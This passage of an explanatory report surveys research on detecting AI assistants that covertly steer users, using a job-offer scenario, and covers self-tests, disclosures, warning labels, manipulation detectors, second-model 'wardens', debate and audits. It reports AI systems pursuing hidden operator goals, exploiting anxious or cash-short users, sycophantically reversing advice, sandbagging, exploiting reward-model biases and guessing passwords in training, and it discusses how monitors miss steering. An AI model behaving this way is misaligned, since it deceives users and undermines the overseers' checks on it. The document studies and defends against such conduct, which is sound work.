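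The adapter was less successful at revealing underlying aims. One model had learned 52 behaviours that all served the hidden goal of exploiting biases in the reward model that scored it. With the adapter, it admitted to 16 of them, up from 2, but never stated the goal. A recruitment assistant with the same adapter might admit that it mentions salaries first and deadlines last, but not that it is trying to get people to accept.

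The model also had trouble reporting behaviours that had been there throughout. It reported these in only 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when the researchers planted the behaviour after training the adapter. Some reports were false alarms. On a test for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, two sandbagging models reported something like it in 33% of responses, but models that weren't sandbagging did so in 15.8%.

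### An answer key for subtle influence

All of this training is easier when researchers can tell whether a report is correct. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to answer questions about their own workings that have definite answers. One question was which "expert", a specialised part of the network, ranked highest for a particular word. One model has 256 experts per layer, and the text gives no obvious clue to the answer, but researchers can look it up. Models could learn to report such facts. Geiping contrasts this with introspection in the usual sense, where nobody can check the report against outside information.

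Researchers can't directly check whether an assistant is subtly steering someone, but they can plant a bias, reward the model for reporting it, and hope it learns to report biases nobody planted. The evidence on whether such skills carry over is mixed. The adapter from Shenoy and colleagues worked on models trained very differently from those it had learned from. But Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour and found no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it behaved before the training.

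Subtle influence is probably harder for a model to report than anything in these experiments. Somebody had described each behaviour in a sentence before planting it, and most of the behaviours were odd enough to stand out. A slight tendency to put good news first might produce only a few extra acceptances per hundred users. If the developer's earlier models all had the same tendency, it wouldn't look like a change, so the model might not mention it when asked about unusual behaviour.

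Experiments could provide some of the correct answers about how an assistant influences its users. Suppose one found that people who discussed a job offer with the assistant accepted it six percentage points more often than people who didn't. The developer could train the assistant to tell users that, which would be far more useful than a denial. But the assistant would be repeating a research finding rather than introspecting, and the next update could make the figure wrong. Where nobody has measured the effect, an honest assistant could tell the user whether its system prompt favours a particular choice, but would have to add that it doesn't know whether its training does.

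## What can a user test in their own conversations?

The user with the job offer can check the assistant's account of itself by asking the same question again with one detail changed, comparing the answer with facts she found elsewhere, and keeping a record of her own opinion. She can do all this in the site's own chat window, where any hidden instruction still applies. Researchers don't always have that advantage. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) points out that auditors who can't query a chatbot by program can either type their questions by hand, which is slow but shows how the full system behaves, or build a copy, which is faster to query but may behave differently.

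### Writing it down first

Before opening the chat, she writes down how likely she is to accept the offer, from 0 to 100, how confident she is in that number, and which facts matter most to her. After the chat, she answers the same questions without looking at her first answers. The difference is evidence about the effect claim. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) used belief ratings in a study of 1,035 people who talked to an assistant that either supported their wellbeing or subtly steered them towards something that benefited its owner.

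Memory is a poor substitute for the written record. People in the choice-blindness experiments gave reasons for choosing photographs they had actually rejected, and she could come to believe just as sincerely that she had favoured the move all along.

If she wrote 45 before the conversation and 70 after it, the assistant may have caused the change, but so may a call with her mother or an hour of thinking. She has no control group to compare herself with. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, the control group talked to the AI system about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats versus dogs.

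Even if a conversation did change a user's opinion, that wouldn't show that the assistant was trying to change it. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) compared voice chatbots that took opposite positions with a non-directive one. The non-directive chatbot still shifted opinions by 0.37 on the study's scale, about as much as one of the other chatbots, which shifted them by 0.38 in the opposite direction.

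### Asking again with one thing changed

She can start fresh conversations to see how the assistant responds from the same starting point when she changes the question slightly. She pastes in the same description of both jobs each time. In half the conversations she adds that she is leaning towards accepting, and in the other half that she is leaning towards staying. This mainly tests the assistant's aim, because advice that follows her leaning suggests that the assistant is trying to please her.

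Jiang, Li and colleagues ran this test on 17 models in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026). They asked each model 30 times whether an everyday choice was good or bad, and kept only the topics on which at least 80% of its answers agreed. Then they opened new conversations in which the user stated the opposite preference without arguing for it. Depending on the model, 5% to 56% of answers reversed. The average for workplace topics was 32%, but more capable models generally reversed less often, so a user of a leading assistant would probably see a lower rate.

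The researchers count every reversal as sycophancy because the user has supplied no new information relevant to the question. That seems too strict for a job offer. Whether a job is right for her depends partly on what she wants, so an honest adviser may well advise someone who longs to leave differently from someone who dreads it. She can also ask about things that don't depend on her wishes, such as the likely rent, or how often firms like this one dismiss people in their first six months. If those estimates change with the leaning she states, proper tailoring doesn't explain it.

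She could also describe the offer as her cousin's and compare the answers. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) similarly compares a model's independent judgement of a situation with what it tells the user who is in it. The study looks for a change in the judgement, so a warmer tone alone doesn't count.

Challenging the assistant is less useful, because it may back down whether or not it was steering the user. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites work by Xie and colleagues in which simple follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" could make models change their response 46% of the time.

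If she knows which employers the site works with, she can test for favouritism by swapping names. She gives the assistant two offers, one clearly better. In half the sessions she puts the partner employer's name on the better offer, and in the other half on the worse one. She also varies which offer comes first. An even-handed assistant should recommend the better terms about equally often in both halves. This is her most direct test of aim, because it changes the site's stake but not the terms. But the assistant may also have good reason to treat two firms differently, such as one firm's history of layoffs, so she should pick firms with similar reputations.

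In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, the same group of researchers (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded which of two options a model recommended with no instruction, then told it to promote the other one. An airline's assistant, for example, recommended a $420 refund over a $150 voucher in all 20 samples until its instructions favoured the voucher. Fourteen of the 15 models followed such goals. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the promoted option in at most 2.1% of replies. A user can't remove the site's instruction to make the same comparison, but she can change which offer it favours by swapping the offers' names.

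She can also describe her situation with the two jobs swapped. In one version she has her present job and is offered the new one. In the other she has the new job and is offered the old one, with every other fact the same. Moving costs money, so "stay where you are" could be good advice both times, but "take the offer" can't be. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a similar test for quarrels, which counts a model as sycophantic if it absolves both sides of the same dispute. Swapping the jobs should expose an assistant that has learned to encourage everyone to take the job they ask about, even if no recruiter ever instructed it to.

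To test the method claim, she asks her question once with her personal details, including the bad week at work and her father's regret, and once without them in a temporary chat with memory switched off. Memory can change the answer even if she types the same words. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites evidence that a model without stored context and real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions can give different responses to identical prompts.

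In the hidden-goal experiment, Jiang and colleagues paired messages that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and its opposite. They measured how often a reply used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to take the promoted option. Among nine open models, the hidden goal raised that rate by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for customers with plenty, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. Surprisingly, customers who admitted to knowing little fared slightly better than knowledgeable ones.

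Different answers may still be what she wants, since someone short of money should hear more about rents. The warning sign is a detail that supports the wrong conclusion. The airline's assistant gave the customer's shortage of money as the reason to take the smaller sum, and she wouldn't need statistics to see what was wrong with that.

### How many sessions does it take?

Assistants vary their answers from one session to the next, so a single pair of answers rarely settles anything. A common standard is that a test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no difference, and detect a real difference of a given size 80% of the time. To compare two percentages, written as the proportions p₁ and p₂, she needs roughly this many sessions in each group:

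n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the two error rates. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 61.2% of shoppers chose a sponsored book with the persuasive chatbot and 22.4% with the search page. Those percentages are of people's choices, but the arithmetic is the same if she counts recommendations. The terms in brackets are 0.612 × 0.388 and 0.224 × 0.776, which add up to 0.411. The gap of 0.388, squared, is 0.151. Multiplying 7.85 by 0.411 and dividing by 0.151 gives 21.4, so she needs about 22 sessions in each group.

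| Rates to tell apart | Sessions in each group | Total time at three minutes a session |
|---|---|---|
| 61.2% and 22.4% (open persuasion in the bookshop) | about 22 | 2 hours |
| 40.7% and 22.4% (hidden persuasion in the bookshop) | about 97 | 10 hours |
| 60% and 50% | about 385 | 39 hours |

A user can therefore catch gross steering in one evening. A determined user could catch something as strong as the covert bookshop chatbot over a weekend, but a ten-point tilt would take a full working week to detect, and few people would spend that long testing before replying to a job offer.

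The more comparisons a user runs, the more likely she is to get a false alarm. If she ran seven independent comparisons on a perfectly even-handed assistant, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 30%. She can reduce the risk of being misled by deciding in advance which comparison matters most to her and repeating any surprising result.

She should also alternate the two versions on the same day. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) gave chatbots the same questions for 30 days and found that their scores drifted. This drift was generally smaller than the differences between chatbots, but Mistral's scores drifted further because its underlying system had changed. If she ran all the "leaning towards accepting" sessions in March and the others in April, she could mistake the effect of an update for flattery.

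### A bias that treats everyone alike

All these tests compare one answer with another, so they cannot reveal a bias present in both. Suppose training has taught the assistant to value pay above living near one's family. It recommends the better-paid job whichever way she says she is leaning, whichever employer's name is on it, and with or without her personal details, even when she reverses the offer. Its advice passes every consistency test, as would that of an honest assistant with good reasons for preferring the better-paid job.

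To get any further, she needs information from outside the system. She could list twelve facts that matter, six for the job and six against, using the contract, public rent figures and a conversation with someone who has left the team. She then asks the assistant for advice and marks which facts it leaves out. The omissions are evidence about the method claim, because if the assistant left out four facts at random, all four would be against the job only about one time in 33.

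An omission means little if the assistant never had the fact. She can ask about it directly in a new session, and a correct answer would show that the assistant could have mentioned it. Her list depends on her own sense of what matters, and the check can't catch the slanted order and wording that Giannouris and colleagues found. Even a complete list of facts wouldn't tell her how heavily to weigh living near her parents, which she has to decide for herself.

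The assistant may also behave better if it detects a test, and twenty nearly identical messages from one account don't look like ordinary use. *Sweet Talkers* cites a finding by Kim and Khashabi that models are more likely to be sycophantic in exchanges that look like conversational feedback than in ones that look like evaluation tasks. So she should write as she normally would, without mentioning bias, and treat a result that shows no bias as weaker evidence than one that does.

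Even if she catches the assistant pushing one option, she won't know whether an operator told it to. The nine open models in the hidden-goal experiment pushed the option in 13.9% of replies when nobody had told them to. Jiang and colleagues also trained detectors to tell these spontaneous pushes from ones an operator had ordered. When the operator had told the model to hide its goal, the detectors scored 53% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Training them on several styles of instruction raised the score to 84%, but a user has no such examples to learn from, so her tests provide little evidence about the origin claim.

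### Testing her own mind

She can restart the assistant 44 times, but once she has read its case for the move, she can no longer judge the move as if she hadn't. So she can measure a large slant in its recommendations much more easily than a small change in her own beliefs.

She can test the effect claim a little better by rating the job again after a week or a month, without rereading the chat. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) notes that a preference people state right after an interaction may reflect how recent the interaction was rather than a lasting change. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month. At that rate, if a conversation had raised her rating from 45 to 70, it would be around 55 a month later.

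She couldn't tell, though, whether the pressure had worn off or she had forgotten a good argument. Some influence also doesn't wear off that quickly. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects on moral judgements that were still present after 14 to 16 days, although only 47 people completed the follow-up. If the offer expires on Friday, she can ask the employer for more time. She will also learn from the reply whether the deadline the assistant kept mentioning was real.

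To test for slow influence, a user needs a longer record. She writes down her opinion on 40 questions, draws 20 at random to discuss with the assistant over the next six months, keeps the other 20 out of their conversations, and then rates all 40 again. The 20 undiscussed questions give her an idea of how much her opinions usually drift, since opinions also change without chatbots. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) cites research that tracked shifts in political attitudes on forums such as Reddit where language models had played no part. She draws the questions at random because she would otherwise discuss whatever was already on her mind, and those opinions are probably the most likely to change anyway. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports a month-long trial that randomized people instead of questions, assigning them to discuss personal issues, non-personal issues or anything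 they liked with an AI system.

For differences between averages, the sample-size formula becomes n = 15.7 ÷ d², where n is the number of questions in each group and d is the difference in standard deviations. With 20 questions in each group, she could reliably detect a difference of about 0.89 standard deviations, which is nearly as large as the typical spread in how far her opinions shift. The comparison may also be unreliable because a conversation about careers can change what she thinks about money.

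Kalla measured a covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations. By the same formula, detecting that takes about 13,600 people in each group, far more data than one person could record. Kalla could use fewer people only if the design reduced the noise, for example by adjusting for each person's earlier opinions, and a user's diary contains much less information for doing this. Even medium-sized effects require a research team. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) planned for 380 people in each of three groups to detect an effect of 0.30. The formula gives about 175 per group, but they wanted at least a 90% chance of detection and a stricter threshold for false alarms.

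Their results also limit what she can learn by switching memory off. People talked with an AI system about relationships over five days, and their views of its competence, its usefulness and their closeness to it changed mainly because they kept using it. Personalisation mattered less. In a temporary chat, the assistant can't use what it has stored about her, but she still has whatever trust in it she has built up over months.

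That trust can affect how she marks the tests, because she may read a one-sided answer as a balanced one. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues on conversations that could move people towards false beliefs or actions that conflict with their values. Users rated those conversations more highly than ones with an ordinary helpful assistant, so she can't use her satisfaction as a score.

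She can at least decide how to score the answers beforehand, for example by asking for a one-line verdict at the top of each and counting only that. A friend who has never used the assistant could do the sorting better, without knowing which version of the question produced each answer. In the hidden-goal experiment, two people labelled 300 replies without knowing the instructions behind them. They agreed more on whether a reply pushed an option (0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether it exploited the customer's situation (0.69). Her friend should therefore record which job each answer favours and not guess why.

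## Do warnings, disclosed instructions and a second AI system protect the user?

A user who tests an assistant on her own needs many conversations to detect a modest slant, and even then she can't tell who ordered it. Someone else could help by warning her, showing her the assistant's instructions, or giving her a second AI system that watches the first. Researchers have tried all three, and most versions reduced the assistant's influence, some by half or more. But in most of these experiments the researchers had instructed every assistant to steer people, while the user with the job offer doesn't know whether hers is trying to steer her.

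### Labels and disclosed instructions

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* describes a July 2026 experiment in which Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They instructed it to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. All participants learned that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the conversation. One group learned nothing else. A second saw an "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third saw the same label on a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

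Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, by 13.1 with the label and by 6.3 with the instructions. The label probably had no effect because people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. At least 98% in every group realised this, and almost 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. The researchers estimated that the instructions weakened the chatbot's influence on all 60 issues. Participants who had read the instructions wrote slightly more messages than the first group, so shorter conversations don't explain the weaker influence.

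The disclosure in this experiment was true. The researchers displayed it on their own survey page, and the chatbot had no information about who had seen it. On a recruitment site, the company would write the card and could leave out any instruction it wanted to hide. A card that falsely denied the instruction would have the same weakness as the assistant's own denial. An assistant that could read the card might also play it down, perhaps by calling it a legal formality. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that a disclosure can mislead because it depends on what the deployer reports, and they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Their result shows how much a user would gain from knowing the truth about an assistant's origin, but she still needs a way to learn it.

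The "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop experiment were also true, but they made no reliable difference. Shoppers may expect shops to promote some products, and the labels gave no information about how the chatbot would do it. It is also easier to object to a policy argument than to a recommendation for a novel you haven't read. Even full awareness may not protect users. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites another shopping experiment in which people who correctly realised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the promoted option.

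A sponsored product can still be good, so choosing it isn't necessarily a mistake. The same is true of the job. If the user learned about the site's fee, she would have a reason to look for missing facts, but she still wouldn't know what they were or whether the job was wrong for her.

### Warning everyone

A general warning is easier to provide because whoever gives it doesn't need to know the assistant's instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short text explaining that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. In one study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In another, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. All the chatbots had instructions to change people's views.

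Across both studies, warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by an estimated 48%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. Some participants in the second study were also told which side the chatbot would argue for. Telling them made no detectable difference, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

"Half" may overstate the warnings' effect. They removed about 2 points out of 100, while people without a warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, so the reduction was closer to a quarter. The two calculations probably differ because they weight the two studies differently, and the 8.4 is itself very uncertain. Some of that movement may not have been persuasion, because the chatbots mostly argued against people's first answers, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time anyway.

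Orchinik and Rand also asked participants how much they trusted generative AI. The warnings lowered trust by 0.8 points out of 100, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This is somewhat reassuring, but a person can report the same trust in AI generally and still discount the next good advice she gets. No participant in these studies read the warning and then talked to an assistant that was giving balanced advice.

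There is some reason to expect warnings to have a downside. A warning shown to every user, whichever kind of assistant they have, has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives a user no evidence about whether her own assistant is manipulative. It can only change how she treats what the assistant tells her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 users have manipulative assistants and the rest have honest ones. Without a warning, each honest assistant would move its user 10 points towards a better decision, and each manipulative one would move its user 10 points towards a worse decision. A warning that halved all influence would spare 100 users 5 points of harm each, but deprive 900 users of 5 points of benefit each.

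Warnings would do more good on balance if they made people discount weak arguments more than good ones, or if bad advice did much more harm than good advice did good. Neither study was designed to measure these effects. A card quoting an assistant's hidden instructions largely avoids the problem of people discounting good advice, as long as the card is true and appears only on assistants that have such instructions.

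### Flagging manipulation as it happens

Ideally, a detector would warn the user only when something was wrong. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested an interface built on that idea with 488 people who asked an AI agent for advice on subjects such as money or privacy. The agent was secretly steering them towards something harmful, such as risky investments. About half of them had the interface, which showed a notice after the agent's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it tagged replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and people could open a reply to see the tactic highlighted and the hidden incentive named. The agent moved people 15.3 points towards its goal without the interface and 3.3 points with it.

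But the interface displayed the agent's own plans rather than detecting tactics itself. Before each reply, the agent had to plan which tactic and incentive it would use, if any. The researchers designed it this way to find out whether accurate disclosures help. They had also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on measures where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. Recruitment sites are unlikely to publish their assistants' plans, so a real version of the interface would have to identify tactics from the text, which the researchers had tried without success.

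Some of the benefit may have come from the notice, which doesn't require a detector. Everyone who used the interface also saw the notice, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the tags. In Orchinik and Rand's studies, a general warning weakened persuasion considerably.

Even with the tags on screen, people offered no resistance in 40.5% of their messages. They challenged the agent's arguments about six times as often as its motives, and only 1.1% of messages asked whether it was manipulating them. People who challenged its arguments more tended to shift their views less, but they may have been harder to persuade to begin with.

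Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a working detector that used an open model to check each reply for five patterns, including flattery and favouring a brand, and delivered alerts through an animated dog. They tested four versions and a control on 150 people who were planning a trip and preparing a work presentation. Brief alerts at the moment of detection reduced how often people followed slanted recommendations, from 71.7% to 53.7%. The other three versions had no reliable effect. One of them also required people to write a response, and its rate of 63.0% was too close to both figures to show whether it differed from either. Each group had only about 30 people, so the one positive result needs to be replicated.

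The alerts seem to have changed what people did more than what they noticed. Participants could flag manipulative replies themselves, but 80% never flagged one, and the groups didn't differ reliably in the awareness of manipulation they later reported. People flagged flattery in 4.0% of cases and followed the accompanying recommendation in 77.0%, the highest rate for any pattern.

### Recognising a tactic and measuring its effect

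A detector that reads the text checks the assistant's method, which may reveal little about whether the text changed the user's mind. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, GPT-4o scored participants' conversations using four earlier frameworks for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion, which produced nine measures. Only one, a rating of overall persuasiveness, was reliably related to how far people's beliefs had moved. Its correlation of 0.14 corresponds to about 2% of the variation in belief change. The other eight had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04.

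The detectors may still have read the text correctly. An assistant can flatter a user without affecting her, or strongly influence her by putting a job's salary first in a list that sounds fair. The same paragraph may sway someone who is undecided but have no effect on someone who made up her mind a month ago. If a detector flags nothing, the user therefore has some evidence about the assistant's wording, but very little about its influence on her.

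The researchers next asked four models to predict the change directly from the conversation and the person's first rating. These predictions were better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, so the models had some idea of who would move more than others. But for a single user, their estimates were barely better than assuming the conversation had done nothing. The best model was wrong by an average of 14.3 points out of 100, while always predicting no change would have been wrong by almost 16, the average amount people moved in either direction.

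All four models are now old, so newer ones may predict better. But even a perfect prediction of belief change wouldn't identify manipulation, because good advice could produce an equally large change. Three of the four models were also about equally accurate whether or not the assistant had a hidden incentive. A company could use such predictions to compare two versions of its assistant across thousands of conversations, which would provide evidence about the effect claim for users in general.

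### A second model as private adviser

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave people a second AI system, called a warden, that read their conversation with the first. The warden could send the user private advice after each of the first system's messages, but it couldn't block anything or see that system's private reasoning. The 120 participants each made four decisions: whom to hire, how much access to a computer to give a coding agent, which strategy to present to a board, and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, chosen at random, the first system had a hidden goal.

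The systems with hidden goals got the choice they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the Gemini 3 Flash it was watching. In simulations where language models also played the users, wardens much weaker than the manipulator still cut its success rate by an average of 21.2 percentage points. These results are encouraging because they suggest that a warden can help protect a user from an assistant that argues better than either of them. However, the manipulators were ordinary models following a prompt and had not been trained to get past a warden.

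The warden also interfered with honest advice. When the first system had no hidden goal, people with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often than those without one. In the investment task, the warden sometimes treated an honest recommendation to maximise expected returns as possible manipulation, and it amplified some users' existing worries about the worst case.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common manipulation is. If 10% of 1,000 advisers were manipulative, a warden like this would prevent 35 manipulated decisions and lose 77 appropriate ones. If each decision matters equally, it breaks even when about one adviser in five is manipulative (35.0 × 0.197 ≈ 8.6 × 0.803). This calculation somewhat understates the warden's value. In the computer-access task, people who became more cautious often proposed a reasonable narrower arrangement, and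 in the board task the warden improved decisions even when the other system was honest. Still, it seems wiser to use a warden where there is reason for suspicion, such as on a site that earns a fee, than in every conversation.

The warden was least effective in the hiring task, where it cut the manipulator's success by 19 points, compared with 38 to 45 points in the other tasks. The 19-point reduction was not statistically significant. The warden also too often mistook honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. Of these tasks, hiring most resembles the user's decision about a job offer. Advice on that decision consists largely of trade-offs, and an assistant can steer her by discussing them in a normal way.

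### Setting two models against each other

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a contest between two AI systems, whereas a warden comments on one adviser. Both systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making statements to a human judge, who decides which of them won. Training rewards the winner.

The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw that the judge can understand. If that is right, each system does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can and pointing out anything the other has missed. Developers could then use debate in training and give users the resulting answers without holding a debate each time.

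Debate looks well suited to correcting a slanted selection of evidence. In the earlier example with ten studies, an assistant showed the user four favourable studies and one unfavourable one, which raised her estimate from 50% to 89%. An opposing system would produce the four missing unfavourable studies, and her estimate would drop to 33%. The first system would then bring up the last favourable study, returning her to 50%, where the full evidence leaves her. This works even if neither system is fair, as long as they have opposing goals and can find the studies.

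*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving a set of equations with questions like which restaurant to visit or which immigration policy is better. In the second kind, which is closer to choosing a job, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer.

A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long and tangled that the opponent knows it contains a mistake but can't find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that the opponent can then only guess where the mistake is, so it has nothing to show the judge. The user has a milder version of this problem whenever an assistant gives her a 300-word answer with a dozen factual claims.

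Early experiments with debate had mixed results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which people debated questions about a long text for one or two turns, which didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that longer debates between skilled humans did help, but debates between GPT-4 models didn't. When researchers later trained models by having them debate themselves, judges' accuracy improved by about 4%. Debate also seemed to help little when the judge had the same information as the debaters, but this matters less for the user, because the assistant knows a great deal about cities and employers that she doesn't.

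*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with strong mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. They judged factual claims after either a debate or a conversation with a single AI adviser that argued one side, and they were more accurate after the debate. The single adviser made people less accurate when it argued against what they already believed. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. An assistant that presents one side of a job offer is much like that adviser.

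The judge should probably be a person. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), researchers led AI judges to start with either a correct or a mistaken belief. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, debate reinforced the starting belief. Accuracy rose by 2.0 or 7.6 percentage points when that belief was correct and fell by 5.1 or 9.1 points when it was mistaken, depending on how closely the belief matched the topic of the debate. A user who let a third system decide to save time might get a more extreme version of that system's initial assumption.

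*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) let models choose which side of a debate to defend and found that they tended to pick the one the judge favoured, even against their own prior beliefs. The second speaker also had an advantage. She should therefore assign the sides herself, keep her own leaning out of the prompt, and repeat the debate with the order reversed. The experiments also partly support the central claim, because models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. But in direct comparisons, arguments against a model's beliefs were rated higher, especially for clarity and relevance, so she shouldn't assume that the better-written case is the more sincere one.

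A debate about the job can help her decide well even if the site's assistant is biased, but a debate about whether the assistant is manipulating her is much less promising. Neither debater has seen the system prompt or the training, so they would have little evidence about aim or origin beyond the conversation she has already read.

### Does it take a manipulator to catch one?

*Risks from AI persuasion* argues that people should come to rely on defensive AI systems, which separate informative from manipulative content, before AI persuasion becomes very strong. After some point it may be too late, because whoever controls the persuasive systems could take over any attempt to certify which AI systems are truthful.

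A second AI system might protect the user, because recognising manipulation may take about as much skill as producing it. Suppose an assistant drafts a hundred replies, predicts which one will most increase the user's enthusiasm, and sends that one. A second system of equal ability can predict the same effect and warn the user.

However, the defender doesn't see the other 99 drafts, so it can't tell whether a single reply that favours the job is the assistant's ordinary view or the most slanted of a hundred. Over many replies, it could notice that the errors keep favouring the same choice, but the user may decide after an afternoon. The defender also has to know which choice she ought to favour. It can check a misstated rent against the correct figure, but if the assistant persuades her that ambition matters more than living near her parents, the defender can predict the change and still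 be unable to say whether it is a mistake.

The experiments give mixed evidence on whether manipulation is easier to detect than to produce. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, GPT-4o was both the persuader and the best predictor of belief change, yet it predicted individual changes poorly. A system can evidently change people's beliefs without accurately estimating how much it has changed each person's. Training can teach it what works on average, as it did with the models that Williams and colleagues optimised for user ratings. But the weaker wardens caught a good deal of steering by stronger systems, so crude manipulation may be easier to recognise than to produce.

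Developers could try to anticipate manipulation by training a model to persuade volunteers of falsehoods, studying which techniques worked, and teaching a detector to spot them. People could check a sample of the detector's results, provided the techniques were simple enough to describe. However, a list of techniques that reliably fool people would be just as useful to a dishonest advertiser. The exercise also works best with claims researchers know to be false, whereas the recruitment site's assistant can steer the user with true ones.

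### What the second system has in common with the first

In the wardens experiment with real users, both systems were Gemini models. Two models from one developer may have learned the same tendency to encourage users, in which case the checker would not flag an encouraging answer about the job. A checker from another developer should reduce this risk, but different companies' models also learn from much of the same writing, and users everywhere tend to like agreeable answers.

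The two systems could also fail together without colluding. Two debaters on the recruitment site might disagree about which offer is better, while neither suggests that the user close the site and ask their current employer for a raise. A developer who trains an assistant against a particular checker may also teach it to steer users in ways the checker misses. Something similar happened in an experiment by Williams and colleagues, where filtered training removed the lies about bookings but the resulting model talked people out of booking.

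She also needs a reason to believe the checker. Participants gave the warden an average trust rating of 3.9 out of 5, although most had little experience of anything like it. A checker with a hidden sponsor could exploit that trust, and she would probably be less suspicious of it than of the assistant. She should therefore ignore any checker that the recruitment site provides, and pick one whose owner earns nothing from her decision. If she needed a third system to check the second, she would face the endless chain of witnesses again.

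She can avoid much of that chain by asking the second system for something she can check herself. She would have to trust a bare claim that the assistant is manipulating her, but if the second system tells her that the assistant never mentioned the one-week notice period, she can open the contract and look, and it no longer matters who built the checker or why. It is probably best to ask for the most important facts against the assistant's recommendation, with a source for each. If the second system finds none, that is only mild reassurance, because it may miss the same things the assistant does and it can't read the site's instructions either.

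## What can auditors with access to the system establish?

An auditor given access by the recruitment site can read the system prompt. If the prompt contains an instruction to favour partner employers, the auditor can show that the origin claim is false without running any conversations. With more access, the auditor could test the effect claim by removing that instruction and comparing how people decide with and without it. To test the aim claim, the auditor could search the model for aims that appear in no instruction, or examine its internal activations as it writes.

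Developers have done much of the published testing on their own models. This testing shows what outsiders could learn with the same access, though it is not strictly an audit, which outsiders must conduct.

### What the training rewarded

Even if the system prompt contains no instruction to manipulate, an auditor has to check the training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two sets of safeguards), describes how a model can learn something from a reward that nobody intended. Some computer-use exercises gave the model a login screen but no password, and the training favoured attempts that guessed common passwords. Staff noticed this in the training records. They then built a test from exercises without the flaw, and every Claude model they tried guessed at passwords in every run.

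Anthropic reviewed all its computer exercises and found that about half rewarded such shortcuts or left room for them. Earlier checks had missed some because the company ran them with older models that weren't capable enough to find the shortcuts.

A reward for encouraging people to change jobs could slip in the same way. It would be harder to detect, because a reviewer can recognise a guessed password in a single record, while a single answer encouraging someone to take a job looks like ordinary advice. An auditor could instead write pairs of equally well-argued answers, one for accepting an offer and one for declining it, and check whether the reward function scores one side higher across hundreds of offers. The auditor would need the developer's help, since a recruitment site that rents a model probably has no access to the reward function.

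### Trials with thousands of people

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen lists several ways to study influence that require few resources, such as testing a model on simulated users or reading logs of real conversations. But she considers randomised trials the gold standard for measuring outcomes, because whether an argument works depends on who reads it, what they already believed and where they encounter it.

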